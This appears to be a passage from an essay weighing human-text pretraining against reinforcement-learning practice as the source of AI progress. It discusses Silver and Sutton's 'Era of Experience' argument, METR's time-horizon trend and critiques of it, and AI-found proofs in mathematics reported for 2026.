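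These students are good evidence against the claim that predicting recordings can't produce strong reasoning. But they aren't evidence that human-written text would have been enough, because the recordings came from the teacher's practice. Someone with only the original corpus and the training software couldn't recreate them without the problems and a checker, so the recordings count as adding to the corpus rather than reusing it. Text from models trained through practice has also spread across the web, so even a base model trained in 2026 may have learned from other models' practice.

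### Experience or human data?

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect practice to become far more important than human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and science, and that this data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want systems to learn over long periods from the results of their actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of a proposed action. They add that a system trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems by spirits, and only interaction with the world would have shown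 the error.

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what would happen, and that they have no real goal because predicting the next token doesn't change the world. He also rejected the idea that human text gives them a useful starting point for learning from experience, since nothing in their training establishes what the right thing to say was. He expected systems that learn directly from experience to overtake language models.

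Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together, and that models first trained on human text had learned through practice to solve difficult mathematics problems. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described pretraining as a poor substitute for evolution. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because its brain doesn't start from random values, and a language model also needs a starting point that isn't random.

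The experiments on practice without early successes support these replies. A network with random weights would never produce a correct proof, so it would never receive a reward. AlphaZero could learn chess without human games because one of two equally bad players can still win, which provides a useful signal from the beginning. Most intellectual tasks lack this property, so a developer needs easier versions of the task or examples to start from.

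Practice also adds little information. In Cheng and colleagues' run, the checker judged about 1.6 million answers, and each judgement provided at most one bit, for a total of at most about 200 kilobytes. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of mathematics must have come from text. But the amount of information doesn't measure how much practice matters, since AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from equally little information per game.

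Silver and Sutton's main argument can hold even if human text is useful. One of their examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more through practice. This is evidence for both sides, because the human proofs gave the system a start, and most of what it learned from afterwards was proofs it had generated itself.

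### What the two stages have achieved together

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. It also reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

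The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

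Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

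Models are much stronger in the subjects where practice is easiest, which is some of the better evidence that practice is responsible for much of the recent progress. The corpus contains plenty of philosophy and plenty of discussion about what makes a good experiment, but a program can't mark either one right or wrong. If the progress came mostly from prediction, we would expect a smaller gap between subjects. However, real work is messier than a test, which would widen the gap whatever the training method.

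Results are much stronger in mathematics, which is easy to check. In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long a basic logic problem must take to solve. One of Anthropic's internal models found the core algorithm with no human input. The following month, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

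A startup that runs another company's model can't normally retrain it, so the weights were probably frozen for those three days. If so, a system with frozen weights can work on a problem for days, build on its own intermediate results and reach a result nobody had shown it. This is strong evidence against the claim that frozen weights rule out discovery, but it doesn't show that the system could retain what it learned for the next problem.

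The proofs are much weaker evidence about offline training, because the models that produced them had practised. No laboratory has published the most useful comparison, which would give a base model of the same size the same software, proof checker and computing time. It would also help to test a third model, trained only on recorded reasoning. If that model found such proofs and the base model didn't, the recordings would contain what the base model lacked, and a learner could get it without ever practising.
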